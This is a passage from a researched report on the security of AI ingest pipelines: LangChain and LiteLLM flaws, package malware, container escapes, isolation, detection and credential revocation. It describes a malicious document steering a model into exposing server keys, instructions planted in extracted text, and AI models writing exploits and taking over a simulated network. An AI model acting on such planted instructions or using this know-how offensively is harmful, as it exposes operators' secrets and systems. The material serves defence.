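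The flaw that exposed keys is more closely tied to AI. LangChain marks its own objects when it saves them, and when it loads one kind of marked object, it fills in the secret named there. It didn't check whether ordinary data contained the same marker. A malicious document could cause a model to include the marker in the data that accompanies its answer. When LangChain saved and reloaded that data, it replaced the marker with a real key from the server's environment. The attacker still needed a way to see the result, such as through the application's output.

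The remaining flaw is similar to the one in Unstructured's handling of attachment names. A prompt template could name a file of examples to load, and LangChain did not check that the file was in the expected folder. LangChain read only a few file types, such as JSON and YAML, but those are common formats for storing cloud credentials.

Each of these flaws depended on the application using a particular feature, so Tokarev overstates the risk in writing that they gave attackers a way into any company's LangChain deployment. SQLite, for instance, is most popular for development and small local installations. The advice to update is still good, and users need at least version 1.2.22 of langchain-core and 3.0.1 of langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite. Version 1.2.5 of langchain-core fixed the flaw involving keys but not the one involving files.

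### Flaws in LiteLLM's gateway

The malicious LiteLLM releases of March and October came from attackers, but the genuine gateway also had serious flaws in 2026. CVE-2026-42208 was another SQL injection. The gateway checks the key in each request against a database. LiteLLM pasted that key directly into the database query, so someone without a valid key could send SQL in its place and the database would run it. The same database held the gateway operator's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers.

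Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that the security company Sysdig saw the first attempt to use the flaw 36 hours and seven minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's global database, which feeds many automatic alerts. LiteLLM had published the advisory on its own project page four days earlier. An attacker watching that page therefore had four more days to prepare than a company relying on automatic alerts had to respond.

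The attacker went directly to the three tables that held the most valuable secrets and knew how LiteLLM spelled their names. Clark thinks the attacker had read LiteLLM's public source code or had help from a language model. Sysdig did not see anyone use a stolen key afterwards, so its report is evidence of a well-prepared attempt but not of a successful theft. CISA's catalogue separately confirms that attackers used the flaw. According to NIST, CISA added the flaw on May 8 and gave federal agencies until May 11 to act.

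CVE-2026-42271 let an attacker run commands through the gateway's feature for testing connections to outside tools. The user supplied the command that started the tool, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-42271* explains that the gateway ran it for anyone with a valid key, including users with very few rights. The flaw was therefore most useful to insiders and people with stolen keys until attackers could pair it with CVE-2026-48710. That second flaw let a caller skip the login check on management pages by putting a false site name in the request. LiteLLM says this bypass worked only if three conditions were met. With both flaws, a stranger could run commands on a vulnerable gateway without a key.

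According to NIST, CISA added CVE-2026-42271, the command flaw, to its catalogue on June 8. LiteLLM had already fixed it in version 1.83.7, which also fixed the SQL injection, CVE-2026-42208. Companies that updated in April because of the SQL injection were therefore protected against the command flaw before CISA's warning. The login flaw remained until version 1.84.0.

Several other flaws came from missing or weak permission checks. LiteLLM reports that until version 1.83.0, any user could change the gateway's settings, and that someone who stole the scrambled form of a password could log in with it directly. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* explains how a user with access to the settings could expose a private file by naming it as the login page's logo. The gateway would then show the file to anyone who requested the logo. Zenity also logged about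 3,900 requests to the gateway's administration pages from 73 addresses, including guesses at default keys.

Some of those guesses would have worked on other gateways. Wiz tested 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways and found that 294 accepted the default master key, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). Updating the software doesn't protect a company that never changes the key. Keeping the gateway on an internal network protects against attacks that use default keys or unknown flaws, until an attacker gets into that network by another route.

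### What attackers do inside

Microsoft (2026) investigated three break-ins and described what the attackers did once inside. In one case, Microsoft is highly confident that the attacker entered a LiteLLM gateway through its exposed interface, and says the evidence fits the combination of CVE-2026-42271 and CVE-2026-48710. The attacker found the database password in the gateway's environment variables and used it to copy the provider keys and the keys that the gateway had issued to its users. The attacker also installed a cryptocurrency miner.

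The attacker who broke into RAGFlow, a program for building retrieval systems, changed it to copy each new AI key as an administrator entered it. The change ran again every time RAGFlow restarted. An administrator who noticed misuse and replaced the keys in the same installation would have handed the new keys to the attacker. After a break-in like this, a company needs to rebuild the software before entering new keys.

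The Kestra attacker exploited the containers' configuration and didn't need a kernel flaw. Docker, a common program for running containers, receives commands through a special file called a socket. The Kestra container had access to that socket, perhaps because its workflows needed to start other containers. The attacker used it to read the environment variables of the other containers on the machine. Access to the socket also lets someone start a new container with any rights they like, so it is roughly equivalent to full control of the machine.

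Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead of in environment variables. This makes keys easier to replace and harder to copy all at once, but a gateway must still hold a key in memory while using it. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, attackers have queried LiteLLM's running process for its master key.

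A company can also lose keys through a supplier that runs its software. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that, by Wiz's count, at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications disclosed security incidents in October and early November. Wiz identified a pattern in which attackers targeted the environment variables where customers had stored their keys. It found no common flaw and not enough evidence to blame a single group. One platform, Zeabur, announced it would close because of its incident.

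Wiz followed two stolen keys. A thief tested each with a single request within 30 minutes. One key then received only 14 to 120 requests a day until the fourth day, when about 800,000 arrived in 30 hours. The other appeared a week later in what looked like a reseller's pool and received 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. More than a million of those succeeded despite restrictions on the key. At list prices, the two thefts together cost over $100,000.

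### Getting out of a container

An attacker who finds no Docker socket and no useful keys inside a container can try to break out of it. Programs use system calls to get services from the kernel, such as opening a file, and Linux has more than 300 system calls. A bug in how the kernel handles one of them can give a process more rights than it should have.

Dirty Pipe, a Linux flaw that became public in 2022, let an ordinary process overwrite files it was only allowed to read. Separate containers on a machine often share read-only files to save space, so a change made in one could affect the others. In 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had written several attacks that gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine, some of them by combining two to four kernel flaws. The model did not manage to take over the kernel remotely, but an attacker who has compromised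 a parser is already running code on the machine and can use a local attack.

A virtual machine shares less because it has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An attacker who takes over that kernel therefore controls only that virtual machine. To get out, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, its simulated devices or the processor. Mythos Preview found one such flaw, a memory error in a program that runs virtual machines. But a small hypervisor offers far fewer places to look for flaws than the Linux kernel does.

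Giving a container access to a graphics chip creates another way to break out of the container. Containers can't normally use these chips, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes the chip and its driver files available as each container starts. The toolkit runs outside the container with full rights over the machine, but it processes information from the container image.

Wiz found two serious flaws in this arrangement. The first, CVE-2024-0132, let a specially made image change where a file path led after the toolkit had checked the path but before it used it. The container then gained access to the machine's entire file system. Although this access was read-only, it included the container system's control socket, through which the attacker could take over the machine. NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024, but it was incomplete, and the company had to issue another, for CVE-2025-23359,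 in February 2025.

The other flaw, CVE-2025-23266, became public in July 2025. A helper program ran outside the container with full rights but accepted environment variables from the image. Linux has a variable that makes a program load an extra library before it starts, so an image could supply both the variable and a malicious library. Wiz exploited the flaw with a three-line image recipe. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

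Both attacks require someone to start a container from the attacker's image, which a malicious PDF inside an existing container can't do on its own. The danger was greatest for cloud companies that run customers' images on shared GPU machines. Teams that download ready-made images for their pipelines, as many LiteLLM users do, were also at risk.

Sharing the chip itself can be risky too. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) repeatedly accessed parts of the memory on an NVIDIA A6000 until bits in neighbouring parts changed. By changing one bit in another user's image-recognition model, they cut its accuracy from 80% to under 1%. The attacker and victim had to be taking turns on the same chip. Memory error correction blocks the attack they demonstrated, but on the A6000 it slows models by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory.

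### Kinds of isolation and what they cost

The most useful way to compare isolation methods is by what the isolated program still shares with everything else, because an attacker has to find a flaw in the shared part to escape.

| Where the parser runs | What it still shares | What an attacker needs to get out |
|---|---|---|
| In the same user account as other programs | Files, network and kernel | Nothing more |
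| In a container | The kernel and any GPU driver | A kernel or driver flaw, or a mistake in the setup |
| In a container with a system-call filter | The parts of the kernel the filter allows | A flaw in one of those parts |
| In gVisor | A small part of the kernel, and any GPU driver | Usually a flaw in gVisor and another in the kernel |
| In a small virtual machine | The hypervisor and the hardware | A flaw in either |
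| On a separate machine with no outgoing network | The channel that returns the results | A flaw in the program that reads them |

A system-call filter tells the kernel to refuse calls that a program shouldn't need. Docker's standard filter blocks about 44 of them. A simple parser that receives a file already opened by another program can have a much stricter filter, because it needs to do little more than read, write and use memory. LibreOffice needs many more calls, so a filter protects it less. Filters slow programs down very little, and their main drawback is the work of finding out which calls each program needs.

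gVisor, an open-source program from Google, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. It handles most system calls itself and passes only a limited set to Linux. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container. Large downloads took 2.8 times as long, and opening a file could take 216 times as long. Google has since changed how gVisor handles files, so the last figure is probably too high for current versions. A parser that spends seconds analysing each PDF would hardly notice a slow file opening, but a program that reads millions of tiny files would.

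gVisor gives less protection to work on graphics chips. It passes many of the program's requests through to NVIDIA's driver on the host machine, so a flaw in the driver may still let an attacker out.

Amazon built Firecracker to run small virtual machines for its cloud services. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report in *Firecracker* that each machine can start running an application in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory. A company assistant that received 300 files a day could open each in a new virtual machine and spend less than 40 seconds a day starting them.

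The cost is reasonable even for training data. Starting a new machine for each of the 238 million PDFs that AI2Bot downloaded for Olmo 3 would take:

238,000,000 × 0.125 seconds = 29,750,000 seconds, or about 8,300 hours

Divided among 100 computers, this would take three and a half days. OCR for RefinedGAW took more total computing time, around 10,000 hours on much more expensive chips, for a far smaller collection. Isolation would take longer in practice, because Python and the parser also need time to load in each virtual machine. A team could reduce this overhead by processing 100 files in each machine before discarding it, but a malicious file could then read or alter the rest of its batch.

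Amazon designed Firecracker without support for graphics chips, so OCR on such a chip needs a larger kind of virtual machine that controls the whole chip. Walters, Younge and colleagues (2014), in *GPU Passthrough Performance*, measured 98% to 100% of normal speed with this arrangement under KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. The chips they tested are old, but the reason for the small loss still applies, since the program accesses the chip almost directly. Wasted capacity is a larger drawback, because when a virtual machine uses only a third of its chip, other virtual machines can't use the rest, although some newer chips can be split into separate partitions.

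A pipeline can often avoid this choice by dividing the work. Poppler and pypdf, the PDF tools that olmOCR uses, do not need a graphics chip. They could run in a small virtual machine, similar to Dangerzone's setup, so that the machine with the chip never opens an untrusted PDF.

### Fewer rights and fewer connections

Isolating a program does little good if it holds credentials for everything else. Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs. A parser needs to read one file and write text to one place. A gateway needs the provider keys but not permission to change its own program files. Microsoft recommends running the gateway under its own account, limiting which database tables that account can use, and giving each team a separate key with a spending limit.

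Rules for outgoing connections can stop an attacker from fetching more tools or sending out secrets. Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing traffic by default and allowing only the addresses a service needs. The LiteLLM attacker's code had three ways of sending out stolen data, in case one failed, and the malware also contacted some of the attacker's servers directly by IP address. Restricting a gateway to its database and a few AI providers would have blocked those connections, whichever program made them.

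An attacker may still use an approved address. The ShadowRay attackers kept their programs on GitLab and later on GitHub, which many companies allow because developers use them every day. The Kestra attacker put the data they gathered in Kestra's own storage, perhaps to retrieve it later through the same interface that let them in. A gateway must be able to contact AI providers, so an attacker who controls it could send secrets to their own account with one of those providers. Parsers don't have this problem because they don't need to contact other services.

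### A compromised parser in two layouts

Suppose a company's assistant accepts documents from customers, and one document exploits an unknown flaw in the PDF parser. The attacker can then run code wherever the parser runs.

In the weak layout, the parser runs in a container on the same machine as the gateway and the workflow tool. To simplify the setup, someone gave the container access to the Docker socket and put all the keys in environment variables. The container can reach the internet and the company's Ray cluster, which has no password because it is on the internal network.

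In the strong layout, a small supervising program receives each upload and starts a new virtual machine that has the file but no keys or network connection. The parser inside it returns plain text, up to a size limit, and the supervisor then destroys the virtual machine. Another program, which never opens the original document, writes the text to the vector store. The gateway runs on a different machine.

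| What the attacker tries to reach | Weak layout | Strong layout |
|---|---|---|
| The document that carried the attack | Yes | Yes |
| Other people's documents | Everything in the shared storage and the vector store | None |
| Keys for AI providers and databases | All of them, through the Docker socket | None, because the virtual machine holds no keys |
| Other programs on the machine | All of them | Only with a flaw in the hypervisor or hardware |
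| Other machines | The whole Ray cluster | None, because the virtual machine has no network |
| The text that the model receives | The whole collection | The text of this one document |

In the weak layout, the attacker needs only the parser flaw, because every later step uses normal features such as the Docker socket and Ray's job interface. Updating n8n, LiteLLM and the kernel would not have helped. In the strong layout, the attacker needs at least one more flaw, either in the hypervisor or in the program that receives the text.

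Even with the strong layout, an attacker who writes a document can choose the text that goes into the vector store. The assistant may receive different text from what an employee sees in the PDF, just as with the budget spreadsheet that displayed $1,000. The text can also contain instructions for the model. Isolating the parser more strongly doesn't help with either problem, because the parser has to output text to be useful.

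The supervisor also becomes a valuable target, because it has access to every upload and holds whatever credential the storage requires. It should therefore be a short program that copies files without interpreting them. Adding a feature that reads each PDF's title, for example, would make the supervisor a parser too and give the attacker another way in.

### What a proof about a kernel covers

Because isolation depends heavily on kernels and hypervisors, a kernel without mistakes would be valuable. seL4, a very small kernel, comes closest because it has a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code behaves as its specification says. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the original proof. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, compared with tens of millions of lines in the Linux kernel, and the proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years.

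The proof rules out memory errors and crashes in that C code, along with any other behaviour the specification doesn't allow. Later proofs showed that one program can't change or read another's data unless the system's designer has given it permission, and that the compiled program matches the C code on certain processors. These results hold only if the hardware and a few parts outside the proof, such as the code that starts the machine, work correctly. The proofs also don't rule out timing leaks, where one program learns a secret by measuring how long something takes.

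A US defence research programme tested this approach on an unmanned helicopter. Engineers ran Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4 and gave professional attackers full control of the Linux system. The attackers could damage that system, which was no safer than usual, but seL4 stopped them from getting out of it or interfering with the flight controls.

seL4 could contain a compromised parser in the same way, but most of a pipeline lies outside the proof. PDF parsers, Python and GPU drivers would run on top of seL4 with all their existing flaws. seL4 would also enforce the permissions its operator chose, including bad ones. If the operator gave the parser a connection to the gateway's database, seL4 would faithfully let the attacker use it.

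Extending the proof to the parser would require specifying exactly what a correct parser does. This is possible for memory safety, and a proof of memory safety would rule out flaws such as PixelSmash. But proving that the extracted text is right would require a rule for what that text should be, and people may not agree on one for a truncated PDF or a slide with slightly misaligned boxes.

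## Detecting a compromise in a running pipeline

No proof covers a whole pipeline, so a team also needs to notice when part of it starts behaving abnormally. The team can look for signs in the packages it installs, the programs it runs and the text the pipeline produces.

| What the team watches | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New packages on the registry | Code that resembles known malware, or odd startup files | A few altered lines that look like a mistake |
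| Differences between a package and its source code | Malware that someone added during or after the build | Malware in the source code itself |
| Processes and system calls | A PDF parser that starts another program | Malware inside a build tool that starts many programs anyway |
| Outgoing connections | Data going to an unfamiliar server | Data going to an address the team allows |
| Decoy credentials | A thief who tries a stolen key | A thief who never tries it, or recognises the decoy |
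| Data and model behaviour | A change that affects many documents or answers | A change that affects only a chosen subject or phrase |

### Packages and their source code

Several companies scan new packages as they appear. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) reports that the company's scanner blocked the March versions of LiteLLM within seconds of publication. Yet PyPI received its first report an hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If both accounts are right, early detection protected Sonatype's customers, but everyone else could still install the malware until somebody reported it to PyPI.

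Comparing a package with its source code can reveal malware that a scanner doesn't recognise. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that part of the XZ backdoor was in the project's release archives but not in its source repository. A comparison would have turned up the extra code, but also many harmless differences, because release archives often include files that build tools generate. The XZ attacker hid the extra code among files of that kind.

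The comparison works better when a project tags every release on GitHub, because a version without a tag, like LiteLLM's in March, then deserves immediate attention.

### Programs and connections

An operating system can record which programs start, which files they open and which system calls they make. For AI gateways, eSecurity Planet recommends investigating unexpected child processes (programs started by another program), deleted working folders and attempts to read credentials from memory.

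These records are most useful for programs with a narrow job. A PDF parser that opens an SSH key is almost certainly compromised, but a workflow tool may open keys routinely. If a team is sure that its parser never needs to start another program, it can block this with a system-call filter. Monitoring matters more for actions that are sometimes legitimate, because banning them would stop real work.

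Records of outgoing connections can expose an attack even if the malicious code goes unrecognised. The March malware sent stolen data to a domain whose name imitated LiteLLM's. According to OpenSourceMalware (2026), the attacker had registered the domain at 16:32 UTC the day before, about 18 hours before the first upload. A rule that flagged connections to domains less than a week old would have caught this, though it would also have flagged some legitimate new websites.

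In June the security company Darktrace noticed a server named LiteLLM-Proxy repeatedly contacting known cryptomining servers. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) reports that LiteLLM-Proxy had permission to use Amazon's AI models. A miner is fairly easy to spot because it has to keep communicating with other machines. Malware that steals keys can be harder to spot because it may need only one short upload, and encryption hides what the upload contains.

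The October malware also had a component that looked in a file on GitHub for the location of further programs to download. Help Net Security reported that the file was empty when Socket's researchers checked it, but the attacker could have filled it in later. Developers' machines contact GitHub constantly, so the malware's requests would hardly have stood out.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a key that looks real but gives access to nothing valuable. A team leaves it where malware searches for keys, such as in an environment variable, and sets up an alert for any attempt to use it. No legitimate program needs the key, so almost every alert deserves an immediate response.

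A decoy key triggers an alert only when a thief tries to use it. In October, this would have been hours after the theft. Some thieves can also recognise a decoy without using it, because an AWS key's identifier encodes its account number, which they can compare with accounts known to issue decoys. A team can avoid this by creating decoys in its own ordinary account. Decoy keys won't detect a thief who only wants documents and has no reason to try the keys.

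### Changes in data and answers

A team can count how many documents each stage of its pipeline accepts, rejects or shortens, and investigate sudden changes. It can also keep a set of test documents with known correct text and run them through the extractor after every update. This would expose an extractor that had started dropping footers from every file, but not one that altered only documents about a particular company.

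Document counts won't reveal a small attack. Adding 250 poisoned documents to Olmo 3's 108 million PDFs would change the total by far less than ordinary variation between crawls does. Test questions won't reveal an altered chat template unless one happens to contain the trigger phrase.

Spending is another useful signal, since people who steal AI keys usually run up large bills. But the July bug in LiteLLM also doubled or tripled some teams' spending. According to LiteLLM, every request still succeeded, and the only symptoms were the higher bill and less reuse of earlier input. Someone watching only total spending could easily have suspected theft.

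Monitoring records can themselves expose secrets. LiteLLM disclosed in March that one of its safety-check features could copy users' keys into spending logs and traces in readable form. Anyone with access to a company's monitoring system could have read the keys. Teams should remove secrets from a record before storing it, and should also restrict who can read it.

### How users found the March malware

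Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, was the first to report the malware in LiteLLM in March. He noticed it because it had a bug. Its startup file launched another copy of Python to steal data, but that copy read the same startup file and launched another, and so on, until his laptop was running about 11,000 processes and he had to force it to restart. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, he says this runaway copying was the only sign he would have noticed.

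FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) includes a transcript of the investigation. When McMahon asked Claude Code what had happened, it first concluded that the processes were harmless. The malware had encoded its program as a string of text and passed it to Python. Claude Code said it ran short scripts the same way, and suspected that one of its own sessions had got stuck in a loop. McMahon didn't believe this and asked it to keep looking. It found the malicious file at 11:40 UTC, 27 minutes after the investigation began.

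Its first answer was a reasonable guess, since stuck tools are much more common than new malware, but it was also the answer an attacker would want. Malware that behaves like an everyday developer tool can get past a person or an AI system that judges processes only by whether they look familiar.

The transcript also helps establish how long the March versions were available. At 11:58, 79 minutes after the first malicious upload, McMahon downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI in an isolated container and found the malware still in it. LiteLLM's figure of about 40 minutes and FutureSearch's own later figure of 46 are therefore too short. According to PyPI's timeline, the first report also came at 11:58 and the quarantine 72 minutes later. This makes PyPI's totals of about two and a half hours and more than 119,000 downloads the most credible.

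Others besides McMahon found the bug. The user dot_treo told Fibonar on the forum Hacker News that they had discovered the malware at essentially the same time and in the same way. PyPI received 13 reports in all. The discovery therefore didn't depend on one unusually alert engineer, but McMahon and dot_treo both depended on the same mistake by the attackers. Version 1.82.7 had no startup file, so it would not have crashed their machines in this way.

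Without the crash, scanning companies would probably still have reported the malware before long. A rough comparison is Telnyx, the telephone package that TeamPCP attacked three days later. PyPI got its first report after an hour and 45 minutes and quarantined the package almost two hours after that. Reports from people PyPI trusts triggered the quarantine automatically, but it still took longer than LiteLLM's.

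### How Freund found the XZ backdoor

Andres Freund discovered the XZ backdoor while measuring the speed of some software, according to his comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024). He wanted the rest of the machine to be quiet, but the program that handles remote logins was using a surprising amount of processor time, even for attempts that failed at once because the username was wrong. Many accounts begin instead with a slow login, and TechSpot's *Linux could have been brought down by backdoor* describes a delay of about half a second. Freund explained that he had not noticed the delay while logging in.

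Freund traced the time to the XZ library, but his tool couldn't identify which function was responsible. He then remembered that a few weeks earlier, after an update, automated tests of other software had produced an odd memory warning. Those two clues led him to the backdoor. He said the discovery "required a lot of coincidences".

Schneier on Security (2024) notes that the backdoor was discovered weeks before Debian and Red Hat Linux would have included it. Nobody had seen an attacker use it. The login program would have behaved normally for everyone except one person with a secret key, leaving little to notice besides its slowness, so a faster version of the backdoor might have gone undetected for years.

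### Attacks that nobody noticed

The number of attacks discovered is a poor guide to the total, because careful attacks are less likely to be discovered. If defenders have noticed 10 attacks, the true total is about 11 if they notice 90% of attacks, and about 100 if they notice 10%. Nobody knows what share they notice in the software that AI systems depend on.

How easily a compromise can be detected probably depends heavily on the attacker's aim. A thief who wants computing power has to use the stolen keys, and the owner eventually gets a bill. A spy can read documents without changing anything, and someone who alters training data may never need to return. We therefore can't infer much from the March malware and XZ about how many quiet attacks exist, but they are good evidence that ordinary checks can miss an attack with no visible side effects.

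A team can estimate what share of attacks it detects by staging harmless ones. It might install a test package that reads a decoy key and sends it to a server the team owns, then see whether anyone raises an alarm. If the team notices only 3 of 20 tests, a month without alarms is very weak evidence that no real attack occurred. A high detection rate applies only to the kinds of attack the tests imitated.

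### Removal and damage in October

The October attack shows how much can happen after a fast detection. Most of the times below come from Help Net Security and TecnoAndroid.

| Time on October 21 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| By 11:45 | Several security companies have spotted it |
| 13:23 | PyPI no longer offers it, after 104 minutes |
| 13:41 | Socket publishes a warning |
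| 14:20 | Docker Hub stops serving the malicious images |
| About 16:10 at the earliest | The attacker tests stolen AWS keys |

The last time is an estimate. Wiz saw the attacker begin testing keys about four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems, and no data can have left before 11:39. Removing the package stopped new infections but did not help a company that had installed it at noon. That company still had several hours to revoke its AWS keys before the tests Wiz observed.

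Defenders can't count on such a delay. When Entro Security leaked keys on purpose, attackers tried them after 17 minutes on average. After the March attack, Wiz saw thieves exploring some victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours of the theft, according to Assured Intelligence (2026). A company that needs a meeting to approve replacing a key would often act too late.

### What revoking credentials can save

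Revoking a key makes the thief's copy useless for new requests. In October, quick revocation could have prevented unauthorised use of AI models and stopped the attacker from exploring the cloud account further. In a few cases, the attacker had time to list the account's users, roles and keys, a common step before creating new ones.

Revoking credentials doesn't recover stolen data. The October malware also collected saved browser logins, cookies and browsing history. A company can change the passwords and end the logged-in sessions, but the attacker will still have the browsing history, which shows what internal systems the company's engineers visit.

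A thief may also have used a stolen key to create other credentials. AWS can issue temporary ones that keep working after the company deletes the original key, unless the company also withdraws the permissions behind them. The company therefore has to look for everything the thief created, which is harder than deleting the keys it already knows about.

The order of the work matters too, because malware that is still running can steal the new keys. The altered copy of RAGFlow was built to do this. Starting Python, or running pip to look for the bad version, set off the October malware again. McMahon had a similar problem in March, when reopening Cursor brought the malicious package back. A safer response is to disconnect the machine, create replacement keys on another one, revoke the old keys together and then rebuild the first machine.

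Some files in Hudson Rock's archive carry no company name, so nobody can warn their owners. Those owners could discover the compromise only from their own records, such as a list of what each build machine installed in March.

### Deleted and incomplete records

The October attacker used one of the stolen accounts to delete the workflow records for both the test and production releases. IT-Administrator notes that this made the investigation harder. LiteLLM had to revise its first explanation of how the attacker got in, though it did not say whether the missing records caused the mistake.

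A company can protect its records by copying them immediately to a separate system whose contents the pipeline's accounts can't delete. An attacker with an owner's token may still be able to block new records, so the separate system should raise an alarm if records stop arriving. Deleting a release's history is also rare enough to justify an alert.

Even when records survive, they may not settle how a compromise happened. LiteLLM believes that a malicious copy of the scanner Trivy stole its publishing token in March. BoostSecurity Labs checked a sample of LiteLLM's build logs from March 19 to 24 and found that every run in the sample had installed the clean version, 0.69.3. The firm concluded that the malicious scanner had not reached that build job.

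The sample isn't enough to support that conclusion, because the malicious version was available for only about three hours and 20 minutes on March 19, and a sample could easily miss one run. But the logs do make LiteLLM's account less certain. A complete record of every run, with the hash of each program it installed, would have settled the question.

### Reporting duties in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of it takes effect in December 2027, but its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer must report any flaw in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. Severe incidents include those that put, or could put, malicious code into the product.

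The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of it. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for a flaw, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for this.

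Everything in the October table happened well within 24 hours, so an early warning sent at the deadline would have come too late to stop the first use of stolen keys. The reporting duty could help more with slow harm, such as the keys from March that still worked in August. It can't help with an attack nobody has noticed, because the 24 hours start when the manufacturer learns of it. The Act also doesn't apply to volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity, and they write many of a pipeline's dependencies.

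### Why most alarms are false

Package scanners face the same problem as the scanners that check models on Hugging Face, because malicious uploads are rare. Suppose 5 of 10,000 new releases are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.95 | 99.95 | 104.9 |
| Not flagged | 0.05 | 9,895.05 | 9,895.1 |
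| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged release is malicious is:

4.95 ÷ (4.95 + 99.95) ≈ 4.7%

The detector raises about 105 alarms, of which about 5 are real. PyPI receives more than 10,000 files a day, so a single day could produce this many alarms. If a person needed 15 minutes for each alarm, checking them all would take about 26 hours.

Catching the last 1% of malicious releases would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, and a third of all alarms would then be real. For half of all alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,000 harmless releases.

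Published test results often hide the problem because their test sets contain so much malware. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (2025), Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues tested language models on 5,115 npm packages, 2,180 of them malicious. GPT-4, now an old model, achieved 99% precision, meaning that 99% of the packages it flagged were malicious. Its combined score for precision and detection implies that it caught about 95% of the malware and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the harmless packages.

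At the same error rates, GPT-4 would raise about 70 false alarms on the 10,000 releases above and catch 4 or 5 malicious ones, so its precision would fall from 99% to about 6%. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a team should still ask for a model's false-alarm rate on ordinary releases before relying on it.

Older tools did far worse. *Bad Snakes* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2023) reported that existing malware scanners wrongly flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless Python packages. Raising the scanners' thresholds to avoid this made them miss too much malware to be useful.

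A second check on the flagged releases can reduce false alarms. If it also wrongly flags 1%, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, only one false alarm in the example would remain. In practice the mistakes overlap, because a harmless package with strange code tends to look suspicious to both. Combining a scanner with a comparison against the source code works better than combining two scanners, because the two methods look for different things.

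The response should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Holding a flagged release for an hour does most users little harm, so a registry could do this about 100 times a day. Replacing every key in a company takes a lot of work, so it needs stronger evidence, such as a decoy that somebody has used.

### Cohen's result

Fred Cohen, an early computer virus researcher, proved in *Computer Viruses* (1984) that no improvement to a virus detector can remove every error. He defined a virus as a program that copies itself into other programs.

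No detector can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus. Suppose a detector D could. Someone could then write a program C that contains a copy of D and uses it to examine C itself. If D classifies C as a virus, C stops without doing anything. If D classifies C as not a virus, C copies itself into other programs. D is wrong about C in both cases.

The proof shows that every detector fails on some program. It does not show how often a detector fails on the programs people upload, and one that made a single mistake in a million would still be very useful. The proof also assumes that D must return yes or no. A registry can let its scanner return "unclear" and hold those packages for a person to examine. This avoids the contradiction, though it delays some harmless packages.

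Cohen's argument concerns predictions about everything a program might do. Sandboxing and monitoring don't need such predictions. A sandbox can refuse every attempt to change another program's files, so C could not spread, regardless of D's output. Monitoring can record the attempt when it happens. Neither method is complete, because a program may do harm through actions it has permission to take.

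Attackers can use the idea behind C in practice by testing their malware against public scanners and changing it until none of them detects it. Companies that keep some of their detection rules private make this harder.

### The UK test of a hardened network without defenders

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network, named Zero Energy, whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. It had separate areas for office work, management and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection on each machine.

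AISI told the models to take control of the research area's Windows machines by recovering an administrator's password hash, and gave them no further guidance. The models started with a network connection but no login details, and built or repaired their own tools as they worked.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
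| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had more access at the start than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could contact protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside.

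That starting position is still realistic for an ingest pipeline, because an attacker who exploits a parser or gets a malicious package installed also begins inside, often with some credentials. AISI plans to test both outside and inside starts in its next version.

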